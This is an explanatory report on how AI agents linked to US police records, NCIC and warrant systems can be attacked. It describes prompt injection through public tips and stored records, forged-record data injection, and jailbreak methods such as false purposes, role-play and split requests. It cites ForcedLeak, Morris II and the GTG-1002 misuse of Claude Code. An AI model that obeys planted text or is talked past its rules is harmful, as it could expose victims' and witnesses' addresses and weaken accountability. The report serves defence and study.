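# Prompt injection, jailbreaking and credential exposure in AI agents with access to criminal records and warrant systems

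## How AI agents are connected to criminal records and warrant systems

Police departments, sheriffs' offices and courts in the United States keep warrants, criminal histories, case files and licence-plate sightings in databases that officers and clerks search throughout the day. Several companies now sell these agencies AI agents that can do some of the searching. An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses and uses software tools to carry out a task.

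Such an agent creates new routes to the records. In prompt injection, an attacker changes what the agent does by writing text that it will later read, such as a tip from the public. In jailbreaking, the user gets the agent to break rules that its developer or operator set. In credential exposure, the agent reveals or misuses the passwords, keys or sessions that other systems use to verify who is making a request. An attacker can try any of these without breaking into a database. The damage depends mostly on what the agent can read and change, and on whose access it uses.

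### One request through the loop

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It can only produce text, so it cannot open a file or search a database itself. Developers surround it with ordinary software that feeds it text, reads its output and acts on parts of it.

Axon, the maker of Taser weapons and police body cameras, has published a sample of one request to its product Axon Assistant. An officer asks aloud, "Can you check plate ABC123 to see if it's stolen?" Speech recognition turns the question into text. The sample then gives the name of a function, "vehicle_status_check", with the plate number as its argument, next to identifiers for the officer, the device and the session. Axon released the sample to explain what it collects from customers' questions for its own product research, so it leaves out how the assistant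 gets its answer. In agents generally, the full sequence runs like this:

1. The surrounding software assembles the context, which is all the text the model has before it when it decides what to do next. At this point the context holds the operator's rules, a description of each tool and the officer's question.
2. The model produces a tool call, a request in a fixed format to run a function. Here the call consists of the function's name and the plate number.
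3. The software reads the call, attaches a credential (the password, key, token or session that proves to a system who is asking) and runs the query.
4. The database returns a reply, and the software adds it to the context as text.
5. The model runs again on the longer context. It may produce another call, perhaps to look up the registered owner, or it may produce an answer for the officer, which ends the loop.

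A plate check takes one pass through the loop, but an investigation could take dozens, with the model choosing each call based on earlier results. Unless a developer has built a check into step 3, the software will run any well-formed call the model produces. Because step 4 adds the reply to the context, anything someone typed into a record can influence the next call.

Officers could search police databases by voice before AI agents were connected to them. In 2019 the radio manufacturer Motorola Solutions offered a voice assistant that could look up only driver's licences, plates and vehicle identification numbers. In the sample dialogue in Motorola Solutions' *ViQi Virtual Partner*, the assistant repeats the plate, waits for the officer to say yes, searches, and reports that the vehicle is stolen. These steps follow a fixed order, whereas in an AI agent the model determines the order, which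 can change with the text it is given.

That text can also persist beyond one question. Axon advertises a single shared conversation that continues across the desktop evidence system, the phone and the body camera. Depending on how much of the conversation Axon keeps in the context, a document that an officer opened at a desk in the morning could still affect an answer at a traffic stop that night.

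### The records behind the tools

The nearest records are the agency's own. A dispatch system holds calls for service, including what callers said and what officers radioed back. A records management system holds incident reports, witness statements and the names of everyone involved. Much of this is free text, and a good part of that text repeats what people outside the police said.

A state network sits above the local systems. A diagram from the North Carolina General Assembly shows one message switch connecting police to the state's criminal histories, sex-offender registrations and handgun permits, to the files of the motor vehicle, court and prison agencies, and to the FBI's federal files. A single connection to such a switch can therefore reach much more than warrants.

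The federal files are in the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), the FBI system through which US agencies share records on wanted people, missing people and stolen property. It held over 19.3 million records in fiscal 2025. The opening chapter of the FBI's operating manual for NCIC, *Introduction* (2026), hosted by Utah's criminal justice network (UCJIS), describes the system as an index of documented information that agencies enter and must keep accurate. The manual has separate message types for making an inquiry and for entering, modifying, cancelling or clearing a record, so an agency could in principle let a program read NCIC records without letting it add or change them.

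NCIC records cover many people besides fugitives. The FBI's May 2026 public notice, *Privacy Act of 1974; Systems of Records*, covers suspects, witnesses and victims in active investigations, as well as people who petition a court to remove someone's firearms. An attacker might badly want to find these people. A warrant entry may also carry a driver's licence number or another identifying number, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Privacy Policies and Warrant Systems*. The Department of Justice (2019) moved criminal histories out of NCIC and into the FBI's Next Generation Identification system.

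NCIC logs every transaction that enters, updates, queries or clears a record, and the FBI now retains that log for the life of the system. The search terms of firearm background checks are an exception. The notice describing this policy also names Amazon Web Services as the current cloud provider, so NCIC has moved to a commercial cloud, though the FBI still controls who may connect.

An agent can expose NCIC data without querying NCIC. The FBI manual on UCJIS distinguishes direct access, the authority to run queries or updates without another agency's help, from indirect access, where someone can see systems that contain criminal justice information but cannot run transactions. The FBI wrote this distinction for agencies and their staff, but it fits software well enough. An agent that can only search incident reports has no direct access, but if a deputy pasted a warrant check result into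 a report, the agent can read it.

### From warrant to arrest

A warrant starts in a court and goes through several steps before an officer on the road sees it. In Utah, for example, court staff enter the warrant, a batch job lists it on the state system, and the responsible police agency receives a message, according to UCJIS's *Updated Warrants* (2024). That agency decides how far it is willing to travel to collect the person, adds identifying details from case reports and citations, and removes the entry once the court recalls the warrant or a jail books the person. Felony warrants also go to NCIC, where the agency adds more detail.

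Suppose a deputy stops a car and gives the driver's name and date of birth to a dispatcher, who types them into a terminal. The state switch searches the state's files and passes the inquiry to NCIC. NCIC compares names and other descriptive text, so the reply may concern a different person with a similar name. It may also list a warrant that a court recalled last week.

For that reason, a match, which police call a hit, proves very little by itself. The FBI writes in the manual on UCJIS, "An NCIC hit alone is not probable cause to arrest." The inquiring agency must first ask the agency that entered the record whether it is accurate and still current. This step is called hit confirmation, and the entering agency must have someone available to answer at any hour. A Department of Justice guide says the hit must be confirmed before any official action on the record, including an arrest, the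 seizure of stolen property or a charge of violating a protection order.

The request usually travels over Nlets, the network that carries police messages between states. Nlets' *General Information* gives the entering agency ten minutes to respond when the hit is the only ground for holding someone, and one hour when, for example, the person is already in custody on local charges. Even a confirmed hit can be insufficient grounds for an arrest. The FBI gives the example of a car reported stolen two years ago. The driver may well have bought it in good faith, so an officer would need further facts to justify an arrest.

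Hit confirmation is probably the existing system's strongest protection against a bad answer from an AI agent, because a person at another agency looks at the original record. But the FBI does not require it for several files that warn officers, including the gang, violent person, supervised release and sex-offender files. Officers rely on those warnings, or on their absence, without calling anyone. Confirmation also begins only when there is a hit. If an AI agent tells an officer that a search found nothing when it should have matched, no second agency learns that anything happened.

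### What the products do in 2026

Almost all public information about police AI products comes from the companies that sell them. Some of it describes a function in enough detail for a buyer to check, and some is advertising.

Axon's plate lookup is of the more concrete kind. Axon's *AI Era Plan Q1 2026 Update* (2026) presents a voice feature called Agency Info as available now, with sample questions about department policy, a licence plate and the description of a suspect on the officer's current call. The data may come from the agency or from Axon's "trusted partners". A later page, Axon's *AI Era Plan*, adds lookups of plates and vehicle identification numbers for "hot hits" from the body camera. That page does not name the database that produces the hit, which could be a local list of wanted vehicles, a state file or NCIC. What the agent's credential can open depends heavily on which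 database it is.

Axon (2026) describes the assistant as a tool that retrieves information, generates reports and supports "workflow execution" across its platforms. The company says final actions remain with the officer but does not list those actions. *Axon Introduces Three New AI Tools During Opening of Axon Week 2026* (2026), a trade-press article, lists lookout alerts among the things officers can produce with the assistant. The article follows Axon's announcement and carries a notice that generative AI helped to write it, so it adds little independent support.

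Motorola Solutions' *AI Helping Law Enforcement?* describes how Assist, the company's current platform, processes a transcript of radio traffic. When an officer reads out a plate, Assist offers the dispatcher a link that runs the search with one click. If the vehicle is stolen, another link adds the plate to the hotlist that plate-reading cameras check. The dispatcher decides whether to click. Assist also fills in fields of incident reports and drafts the officer's narrative from emergency calls, witness statements, body-camera transcripts and material from the public. Motorola Solutions' *Mission-critical. AI-powered* also lists voice-driven database searches and pre-filled dispatch and records forms.

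Motorola Solutions has advertised warrant checks by voice for some years. In an example on its ViQi page, a user asks the assistant to check an Australian driver's licence, and it replies that it has found three outstanding warrants. The example shows what the company wants a voice assistant to return, but it does not establish that any US agency has connected Assist to NCIC.

TRULEO, a smaller company, uses the word "agent" most freely. In a press release, it says its agents run on the police department's premises, analyse plate-reader data for vehicles that travel together, gather intelligence across databases, map jail calls and write case briefs with citations. It quotes an analyst at the Arizona Department of Public Safety who says the product searched seven plates that she would otherwise have entered in two separate systems. The function she describes is plausible, but her account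 is a testimonial. TRULEO gives no error rates, does not name the databases and mentions neither NCIC nor any ability to change a record.

These descriptions contain no documented case of an AI agent querying NCIC or altering records by itself. The closest automatic connection to NCIC does not involve a language model. Verkada, a maker of security cameras, announced in *Live NCIC Integrations in Select States* (2025) that police customers in Arkansas, California, Illinois, Kentucky and North Carolina could receive an alert whenever a camera captured a plate that appears in NCIC. The software makes a fixed comparison and cannot start other searches on its own. Verkada notes that a camera vendor needs a state's approval before it can connect, and a vendor of AI agents would presumably need similar approval.

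Whether the AI writes to records is less clear. Motorola states that its AI does not take consequential actions on its own, and a dispatcher does have to click before a suggestion reaches the hotlist. But text that Assist drafts ends up in an official report once an officer accepts it, and a pre-filled field becomes part of the dispatch record, so the software influences what is recorded even when a person formally enters it. Whether that person catches a mistake depends on how much of the underlying material they look at before clicking.

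### Whose access the agent uses

When the software queries a records system, it has to present a credential. It can pass along the identity of the officer who asked, or use a service account, which belongs to a program.

When an agent queries the records system under the officer's identity, the system applies the officer's own permissions. A records clerk who cannot open sealed juvenile files cannot open them through the agent either, and the log shows the clerk's name. Motorola Solutions describes a similar arrangement for Assist Chat, where users can find incident information only if they have permission to see it. Axon's sample request includes a user identifier, and the company says it authenticates every interaction and can audit it. Neither company explains which credential the database receives. An application can check the officer's login and record the officer's name in its own log,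 but still run every query through one account that all users share.

A service account is simpler to build, and some tasks seem to need one. TRULEO's chief executive says the company's agents "work around the clock inside the department firewall". An agent that works when nobody is logged in cannot use an officer's live session, so it presumably has a stored credential, though TRULEO does not say what kind. A service account needs enough access for every task anyone might give the agent. Every request reaches the records system from the same account, whether a homicide detective or a trainee typed the question, so the agent's own software has to tell users apart.

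This is hard to reconcile with the FBI's rules. The manual on UCJIS requires the person who receives a request for criminal justice information to make sure that the requester is allowed to have it, and an unauthorised request can lead to criminal proceedings. The rule is written for a human recipient. NCIC's permanent log helps investigators reconstruct events only to the extent that each query identifies the person behind it. If the queries all come from one service account, the log shows that the agent searched for a name, but investigators would need the agent's own records to find out on whose behalf. The CJIS Security Policy, the FBI's security requirements for everyone who handles criminal justice information, covers accounts and logs in more detail.

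Using the officer's identity for the agent is the safer choice on the whole, since it limits the agent to what one person can see. That limit is weaker in policing than in, say, a company's payroll system, because patrol officers cannot know in advance whom they will stop, so their logins typically let them look up almost any name or plate. If hostile text takes over the agent during an officer's session, it can make the agent run any of the same searches, and the log will attribute them to the officer, who did not request them.

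### The county agent

From here on, the worked example is the county agent, an assistant at the warrant desk of a sheriff's office. The agent, the county and everyone in it are invented, but real warrant desks do this work. LAPD's *Warrant Teletype Unit Training Guide* (2021) describes a desk that gives warrant information to the department's own officers and to outside agencies. The desk also sends out a sheet so that an agency holding someone can judge whether the warrant matches that person.

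The agent has four tools:

- It can read public tips. Anyone can submit one through a form on the sheriff's website, without giving a name, and can attach a file.
- It can search local records, which include incident reports, dispatch notes and jail bookings.
- It can query warrant files in the state system and NCIC. The county has allowed inquiries only, so the agent cannot enter, modify, cancel or clear a warrant.
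- It can send email, both inside the office and to other agencies, because the desk has to answer both.

The county gave the agent a service account, since it sorts tips overnight. During the day, deputies and clerks also type questions to it.

On an ordinary night, someone sends a tip claiming that a man with an outstanding warrant is staying at his cousin's house. The agent searches local records for the name and finds an old burglary report with a date of birth. It queries the warrant files with the name and date of birth and gets a match. It then emails a summary to the morning sergeant, with a reminder that the match still needs confirmation. The agent's context now contains the tip, a confidential report and a warrant record, and the agent can still send email. The tip is untrusted content, meaning text in the context from someone with no authority over the agent. The witness's words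 in the burglary report are also untrusted content, even though a deputy typed them.

Three kinds of people might want to misuse this arrangement. A suspect may want to know whether a warrant exists, or want the desk to overlook it. He can send tips, or talk to a deputy who writes his words into the files. An outsider, such as an abusive former partner looking for a victim's new address or a criminal group looking for a witness, has no account and can reach the office only through the tip form and the desk's public email address. A dishonest employee has a login and can talk to the agent directly, but she has no lawful reason for the search. She may also lack permission to run it under her own name, but the agent's service account may let her run it anyway.

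## Prompt injection: instructions hidden in tips, files and records

An outsider with no account can use the tip form to put text into the county agent's context alongside the sheriff's rules. Prompt injection is possible because a language model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from information.

### One stream of text

Before a model runs, software splits the context into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model predicts a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer or tool call is complete. It runs the same calculation on the sheriff's rules, the deputy's question and a stranger's tip.

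David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data in a prompt. His example is a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV that tells the model to approve him for interview. The candidate has no access to the recruiter's system and only needs to know that some software will process his CV.

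Developers try to separate instructions from documents by labeling the documents in a model's context and training the model to give the operator's rules priority over anything in them. This makes the model less likely to follow a command in a tip, but it may still do so, whereas a properly built database query never runs a visitor's text as a command.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) credits Perez and Ribeiro with the first systematic study of the direct form, a kind of jailbreaking in which the user types the hostile text. In 2023 Greshake and colleagues extended the idea to text planted in outside documents. Many researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and it is the form that matters for a tip line.

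### A definition, and where it falls short

Ge also gives a formal definition. Let f(x, s) be the tool calls that an agent makes when it receives input x while the systems around it are in state s. An attacker appends some text, δ, to the input. The attack succeeds if two conditions hold:

- f(x ∥ δ, s) ≠ f(x, s), where the sign ∥ joins two texts. On the same task, the agent makes different calls with the attacker's text than without it.
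- At least one call in f(x ∥ δ, s) lies outside the set of calls that the agent has authority to make.

The second condition matters most because an honest tip can also change the agent's calls. If a member of the public adds another suspect's name to one, for example, the calls should change.

It is also hard to apply. Ge concedes that nobody can list every authorised call for a task described in ordinary language. The county agent's authorised tools are easy to list, since the county approved all four, but whether it may search for a particular woman's name depends on why it is searching. The authorised set is useful here only if it contains whole calls, including the name in the query and the recipient of the email.

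Two attacks that would matter to police fall outside the definition. Planted text can lead the agent to skip a warrant check, which removes a call without adding an unauthorised one. Planted text that only distorts the wording of a summary may not change the calls at all. Both are still prompt injection in the ordinary sense, because an outsider's text has changed what the agent does.

### From a public tip to an unauthorised search

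Suppose a man wants the new address of a former partner, who has moved into the county and reported him to the sheriff.

1. He fills in the tip form without giving his name. The first half of the tip is unremarkable: it names a wanted man and a house where he might be staying. The second half imitates the warrant desk's own procedures. It presents a search for the woman in local records as a routine part of handling the tip, and it gives an email address for the results.
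2. Overnight, the agent picks up the tip, and the full text enters its context.
3. The model produces a search for the wanted man, as it would on any night.
4. It then produces a search for the woman, which the software runs with the service account's credential.
5. The records system returns her complaint, including her address, and the software adds it to the context.

The attack meets Ge's definition at step 4. Without the second half of the tip, the agent would have searched for only one person, and nobody at the warrant desk had a reason to search for the other. Yet the records system received a valid request from the service account, like any other that night. The agent, which can send email, now has the woman's address in its context.

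This could fail, because the man does not know what tools the agent has or how the sheriff worded its rules, and a well-trained model may ignore his text. David C expects that attackers will usually need to refine their attempts, and he advises operators to watch for failed tool calls as an early sign. But an anonymous form lets the man easily submit a new version every night, and only one has to work.

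Security researchers have demonstrated a very similar sequence on Agentforce, a commercial product from the software company Salesforce that lets businesses build AI agents on top of their customer databases. The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) describes a flaw that the firm Noma Security found on 28 July 2025. It affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Salesforce's web form for sales enquiries switched on. According to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, the attack began with hostile text in the form's description field. When an employee later asked the agent a normal question about that enquiry, the agent followed both the employee's request and the planted instructions. It queried the database for other customers' details and leaked them through a web request for an image. This was a proof of concept rather than a theft, because Noma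 ran the server that received the request.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce responded by restricting the agent to trusted web addresses and securing an expired domain that an attacker could have used. These steps limit where the agent can send data, but they do not make the model better at recognising hostile text. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes another Agentforce attack, reported in April 2026, that also started in a public enquiry form but sent the data out by email. Microsoft patched a comparable flaw in its Copilot assistant, where the hostile text arrived through a form in SharePoint, its document-sharing product.

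As in the Salesforce cases, an agent that handles a sheriff's tip form reads anonymous text and has access to a database of other people's details. We can't tell from those cases whether a given police product would fail in the same way, because that depends on the product's tools and outgoing connections.

### Ways into police work

Researchers have shown that instructions planted in web forms, emails, shared documents and web pages work against AI products made for businesses or programmers. That police systems are also vulnerable is an inference from these results, and it is stronger for some kinds of material than for others.

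- Tip forms come closest to a demonstrated case, because of the Salesforce attacks. A model already processes public tips at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). In the department's inventory of its AI systems, the entry DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* covers a tool from the data company Palantir that has been in use since 2 May 2025. It writes a short English summary of each web tip and suggests a category from a fixed list. The entry mentions no attack. With only those two outputs, planted text could make a tip look more or less urgent, but it could not start a search. The danger is probably greatest with tips in other languages, where an analyst sees an English summary first and has to click for a translation of the details.

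- Emailed and shared documents have carried working attacks in office software. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* recounts several. In one, called Morris II, a hostile email entered the database of an AI email assistant, which then wrote further emails that contained sensitive information and a copy of the hostile text. In another, GeminiJack, instructions in documents and calendar entries sent company data to an outside server once Google's enterprise search retrieved them. A warrant desk receives attachments from strangers and from other agencies, so the same route is open in principle.

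- Social media posts resemble the public web pages on which researchers have tested agents. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, planted text in a product review on a test shop and in comments on a site for programmers, and commercial agents acted on it. An agent that collects a suspect's posts would be reading text that the suspect wrote, quite possibly in the expectation that police would look. Its use against police remains an inference.

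- Court filings are also an inferred route. A party to a case writes the filings and can hide text in them much as the job candidate hid text in his CV. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that one ICE tool uses generative AI to extract information from "rap sheets and warrants". Officials write those documents, which makes them harder to tamper with, though an official may repeat what a witness or complainant said.

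- Seized phones give a suspect more room than almost any other source, since he controls most of the text on the device. Someone who expects to be arrested could leave a note there for whatever software examines it. FedScoop lists the review of mobile-device data among ICE's newer uses of AI. An attack by this route is inferred.

- Transcripts of emergency calls and body-camera audio reach a model when Motorola Solutions' Assist drafts a report from them. To exploit this, a caller or driver would have to say the words aloud, and speech recognition would have to transcribe them well enough to keep their effect. A dispatcher or officer would hear them too. This route is inferred as well, and it looks like the hardest of the six.

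The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that helps state and local governments with security, considers prompt injection "likely an increasing threat" to them. Its *Prompt Injections* (2026) bases this assessment on how widely these governments have adopted generative AI, how susceptible the technology is, and attackers' interest in it. Help Net Security cites a 2025 survey in which 82% of 51 state and territorial chief information officers said their employees used generative AI in daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. Most of that use is office work such as summarising documents and answering email. The survey does not measure how many agencies have given a model access to criminal records.

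### Stored injection: text that waits for a query

In the tip example, the agent read the hostile text within hours. An attacker can also leave text in a database field and wait for someone's query to retrieve it, which researchers call stored injection. Park, in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, describes how it works in Pandora, a test agent that the security company Trend Micro built to study agents with database access. Pandora answers a question in four steps:

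1. A model classifies the question, to determine what the user is after.
2. A model translates it into SQL, the language in which programs query databases.
3. The database runs the query. No model takes part in this step.
4. A model receives the results and summarises them for the user.

The hostile text enters at step 4. In Park's scenario, it is in a field that a customer fills in, such as feedback or delivery instructions. A customer-service worker asks for that customer's purchases. Her question is legitimate and the SQL is correct, but the database returns the planted text along with the purchases, and the software pastes the whole result into the prompt for the summary. Instead of summarising, the model writes an email that imitates a notice from the company's IT security staff, with a genuine-looking link to a malicious site. Because the service can send email, the message reaches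 her colleagues from inside the organisation.

Park describes a variant that exploits search by meaning. Many agents find documents with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about, so texts on similar subjects have similar numbers. An attacker submits an entry whose title resembles questions users are likely to ask. The system computes an embedding for the title and stores it with the hostile content. When anyone later asks a similar enough question, the system retrieves that entry, so one submission can affect many users over a long period.

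Trend Micro, which sells security products, built Pandora as a demonstration. Its work shows that this attack route exists but doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed against a finished police product.

Police records, however, suit this attack rather well. A suspect can say something to a deputy, who types it into an incident report. The records system lists the deputy as the author, and the report may stay on file for years. Suppose a clerk later asks the county agent for everything on that suspect's brother. The agent retrieves the old report, and the suspect's words enter the context under the deputy's name. A check on the tip form would not catch them, because they entered through the report. The log would show a lawful query by a clerk, so an investigator trying to learn why the agent misbehaved would have to read every record the query returned. The text could even have entered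 the file before the county bought the agent.

The effect can also spread. Ge warns that an agent that writes to a shared store may add more hostile entries as it works. The morning sergeant could do the same by pasting one of the county agent's summaries into a case file.

### Agent data injection: false records instead of commands

An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it commands. In July 2026, Choi and colleagues named one such attack "agent data injection". An outsider's text passes for data from a reliable source, so the agent continues with its user's task but works from false facts.

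Tools usually return their results as structured records. An email record has fields for the sender, subject and body, with punctuation marking where each field begins and ends. The email service fills in the sender, so an agent has some reason to rely on it, but whoever wrote the message controls the body. An attacker can therefore send an email whose body includes text laid out like a second email record, with a sender of the attacker's choosing. A conventional program follows the punctuation exactly and finds one email with a strange body, while a model often treats the same text as two emails, one of them from a trusted person.

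Choi and colleagues express the difference in symbols. Let I be the agent's instructions, T the trusted data in its context, U the untrusted data, and A the attacker's text, which always arrives inside U. The sign ≈ means the model produces almost the same output in both cases.

Injected commands: LLM(I, T, U ∥ A) ≈ LLM(I ∥ A, T, U)

Injected data: LLM(I, T, U ∥ A) ≈ LLM(I, T ∥ A, U)

Injected commands make the agent behave as if the attacker had edited its instructions, while injected data makes it behave as if the attacker had edited the trusted records. A filter that looks for commands will find little to flag in injected data.

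Police receive false tips all the time, and a deputy can discount a tip because she knows a stranger sent it. But agent data injection hides the source by making the false statement appear to come from a colleague or a police database.

The researchers first tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on simple questions, such as who had sent an email. Of the 157 test cases, 112 used structured records, such as emails, calendar entries and comments, and 45 used descriptions of web pages. The models gave the attacker's false answer in 31.3% to 43.3% of attacks on structured records, depending on the model, and in 33.3% to 100% of attacks on web pages. The attack still worked on GPT-5.2 in 38.8% of cases when the researchers used dollar signs where the real format has quotation marks. Forging a complete record mattered more than getting the punctuation right, as attacks that used loose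 false fields succeeded only 11.8% to 20.0% of the time.

They then tested a whole agent, running on GPT-5.2, in a simulated workplace with email, chat, banking and travel tasks. Without added defences, 49.1% of 108 data injection attacks succeeded, compared with 0.2% of 935 command attacks. The command attacks came with the existing benchmark, and developers have had time to train models against that style, whereas the researchers wrote the data attacks for this study. The 0.2% rate is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would handle a new command written by someone who adapts it to the target. The 49.1% rate still suggests that training a model to ignore commands leaves it exposed to false data. Only the strictest of the defences they added stopped every attack.

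Some of the attacks also worked on finished products. When connected to email, ChatGPT and Claude named the forged sender as the author of a message. The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI ran an attacker's command because a forged comment seemed to come from the person in charge of the project. They also approved malicious code without inspecting it. The attacker's description of the code contained a fake copy of the agent's request to inspect it, followed by a harmless-looking reply, so the model proceeded as though it had already inspected the code. All three agents asked the user for permission first, but the explanation they showed was based on the same false data. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports.

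Choi and colleagues did not test police software, but both tricks could be tried on an agent at a warrant desk. A stranger's email could contain what looks like a second message, from a neighbouring sheriff's office, asking whether a certain man is wanted. The desk answers such questions every day, so the agent's reply would look routine. Or a tip could contain a fake warrant query and an empty result. If the model treats the query as already run, it may never run the real one, and without a hit a second agency would have nothing to confirm.

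The attacker needs to know roughly how the agent's records are laid out. The researchers learned this by reading open-source code, running products on their own machines, or jailbreaking a model until it revealed the format. Police agents may be harder targets than the ones in the study, because an outsider cannot easily install a police product at home and the weak results for incomplete records suggest that a poor guess would often fail. But a police product that runs on a commercial model may share its tool-call format with other products, which anyone can examine, and an employee with a login may be able to see the desk's records on her screen.

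## Jailbreaking: persuading the agent to break its own rules

An employee at the warrant desk can type to the county agent directly, so she does not have to hide text in a tip. If she gets the agent to run a search that the sheriff's rules forbid, she has jailbroken it. The agent is meant to carry out her requests, unlike those of the stranger who writes a tip, but only within limits that the developer and the sheriff have set.

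An operator can try to make a model ignore every command in a tip, but an agent that ignored commands from deputies and clerks would be useless. The model has to judge each of their requests on its content, and usually has only the user's word for why she wants a record.

An outsider who has stolen a deputy's password can also attempt a jailbreak. He has no authority, but the software passes his messages to the model as the deputy's, so the model treats him as the deputy. The agent may be especially useful to him because it accepts questions in ordinary English, while police systems use codes and message formats that staff learn in training.

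### Staff who search police databases for private reasons

Police employees have long misused records databases, often to look up current or former partners. In the Los Angeles County District Attorney's *Bell Police Officer Charged With Illegally Accessing DMV Information* (2026), prosecutors accuse an officer of searching California's motor-vehicle records for his ex-girlfriend's former boyfriend and placing a GPS tracker on her car. New Jersey prosecutors have charged another officer with repeatedly accessing NCIC outside his duties but have not disclosed what he looked up, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ police officer charged after accessing crime database outside official duties*.

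Sometimes a person without a login asks an officer to look up a record. Court documents described in WSOC-TV's *SBI* (2026) allege that a drug suspect in North Carolina grew suspicious of a buyer and asked a Charlotte officer to check the buyer's plate. The officer allegedly told him that the plate belonged to an undercover officer. The Independent Police Conduct Authority's *Officer convicted and sentenced to community service after unlawfully accessing Police database* (2026) reports that a New Zealand court convicted an officer who had looked up an arrest for a friend and then asked the friend to delete the messages.

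Nobody counts such misuse across the United States. The Associated Press requested records from state agencies and big-city police departments and found more than 325 instances between 2013 and 2015 in which employees who misused databases were fired, were suspended or resigned. Truthdig's *Police Officers Nationwide Are Using Law-Enforcement Databases Illegally for Corrupt, Personal Ends* reports that count and adds that the true number was surely far higher.

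California has better figures because it requires agencies to report misuse of CLETS, the state network that gives them access to NCIC and other files. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained the reports and found a record 7,275 violations in 2023. One sheriff's department accounted for 6,789 of them because it had used the system for gun-permit checks, which the rules forbid. Other agencies accounted for the remaining 486. Between 2019 and 2023, misuse of CLETS led to 55 suspensions, 50 resignations and 42 firings, but only seven criminal convictions.

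Recent counts focus on licence-plate cameras, many of them from the company Flock Safety. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists 279 incidents, including wrongful stops after camera errors as well as misuse by staff. The institute is a law firm that is suing two cities over such cameras. Jacobs's *Dozens of police officers accused of using license plate cameras* reports a narrower Washington Post count, based on police and court records, of at least 50 officers accused of misusing plate readers.

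These numbers are probably well below the true total. Of the several dozen stalking cases in the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*, only a few first surfaced through internal investigations, and most came to light after victims complained.

Training has not prevented the problem. According to the Maryland Office of the State Prosecutor's *Statement of Facts* (2025), NCIC users must take a class and pass a test every two years, and one sheriff's office tells them in the class and in writing not to run searches for personal use.

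Asking officers for a reason also does little if nobody checks the answer. Flock used to make officers type a reason for each search, and EFF found entries such as "LMAO" and "idk". IBTimes Australia's *Cops Searched Flock's 19,000-Camera Surveillance Network for Reasons Like 'LMAO' and 'IDK'* reports that "TBD" appeared in more than 6,300 searches. Flock has since replaced the text box with a list of offences, but EFF objects that the system still requires no proof that the officer's choice is true.

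### One request, and why the agent might refuse it

Suppose a clerk at the warrant desk wants her former partner's new address. Under the sheriff's rules, the agent may search for people only when the work requires it. If she admits that her interest is personal, the agent will probably refuse.

The agent refuses because of its training. Developers show a model many examples of improper requests and reward it for declining them, which adjusts the numbers inside the model so that it is more likely to refuse after similar text. Every word in the context, including the clerk's, can raise or lower the probability of a refusal. Software also commonly picks each token with some randomness, so the agent may refuse a request for an address one day and answer the same request the next.

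In a permission check, by contrast, the records system looks up the clerk's account in a list to determine whether it may open the file. Her reasons and wording don't affect the result, and neither does repeating the request.

This matters because the clerk can keep trying. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent wrongly complies with 2% of her attempts. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model may refuse one wording nearly every time, and a person who sees each refusal can work out what to change.

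Better training would not fully solve this, because some proper requests look identical to improper ones. A deputy who has to serve court papers on the same man needs the same address and would ask for it in much the same words. The two requests differ in purpose, which the model cannot observe. If the developer trains the model to refuse more readily, it will also refuse the deputy more often.

### How users get round a refusal

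The simplest method is for the clerk to claim falsely that the search is for an open case. The agent may then run it as ordinary desk work. This hardly looks like an attack, and officers already do the equivalent when they enter a false reason in a search form.

A user can also assign the model a role or describe a situation in which the usual rules would not apply, such as a software test or a training exercise about invented people. The model tends to continue the text in a way that fits the scene. If the scene is unlike the examples from which the model learned to refuse, it is less likely to refuse, even though its tool still connects to the real database.

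Some users split the request so that no single part looks improper. The clerk could ask which recent reports mention a certain car, then where one of those incidents took place, and later who else lives on that street. Each question is normal at a warrant desk, and she combines the answers herself. If she asks the questions over several days in separate conversations, the agent may never have all of them in its context at once.

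A user can also pressure the agent over many turns in one conversation. She starts with requests that the agent should grant and moves towards the forbidden one in small steps, or she disputes each refusal until the agent complies. The agent's earlier answers stay in the context, so once it has discussed a person's case at length, giving one more detail can seem a natural continuation.

### GTG-1002: a model misled about its work

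Attackers combined two of these methods, a false purpose and a split request, in a real espionage campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the campaign, which the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

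The group got past Claude's training in two ways:

- Its operators posed as employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping to test defences. Security firms really do hire people to break into their clients' networks, so the story was plausible.
- Its software divided each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and no instance had the wider malicious purpose in its context.

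Anthropic estimates that Claude then carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The human operators mostly made a few larger decisions, such as when to move from scouting a network to attacking it and which data to take.

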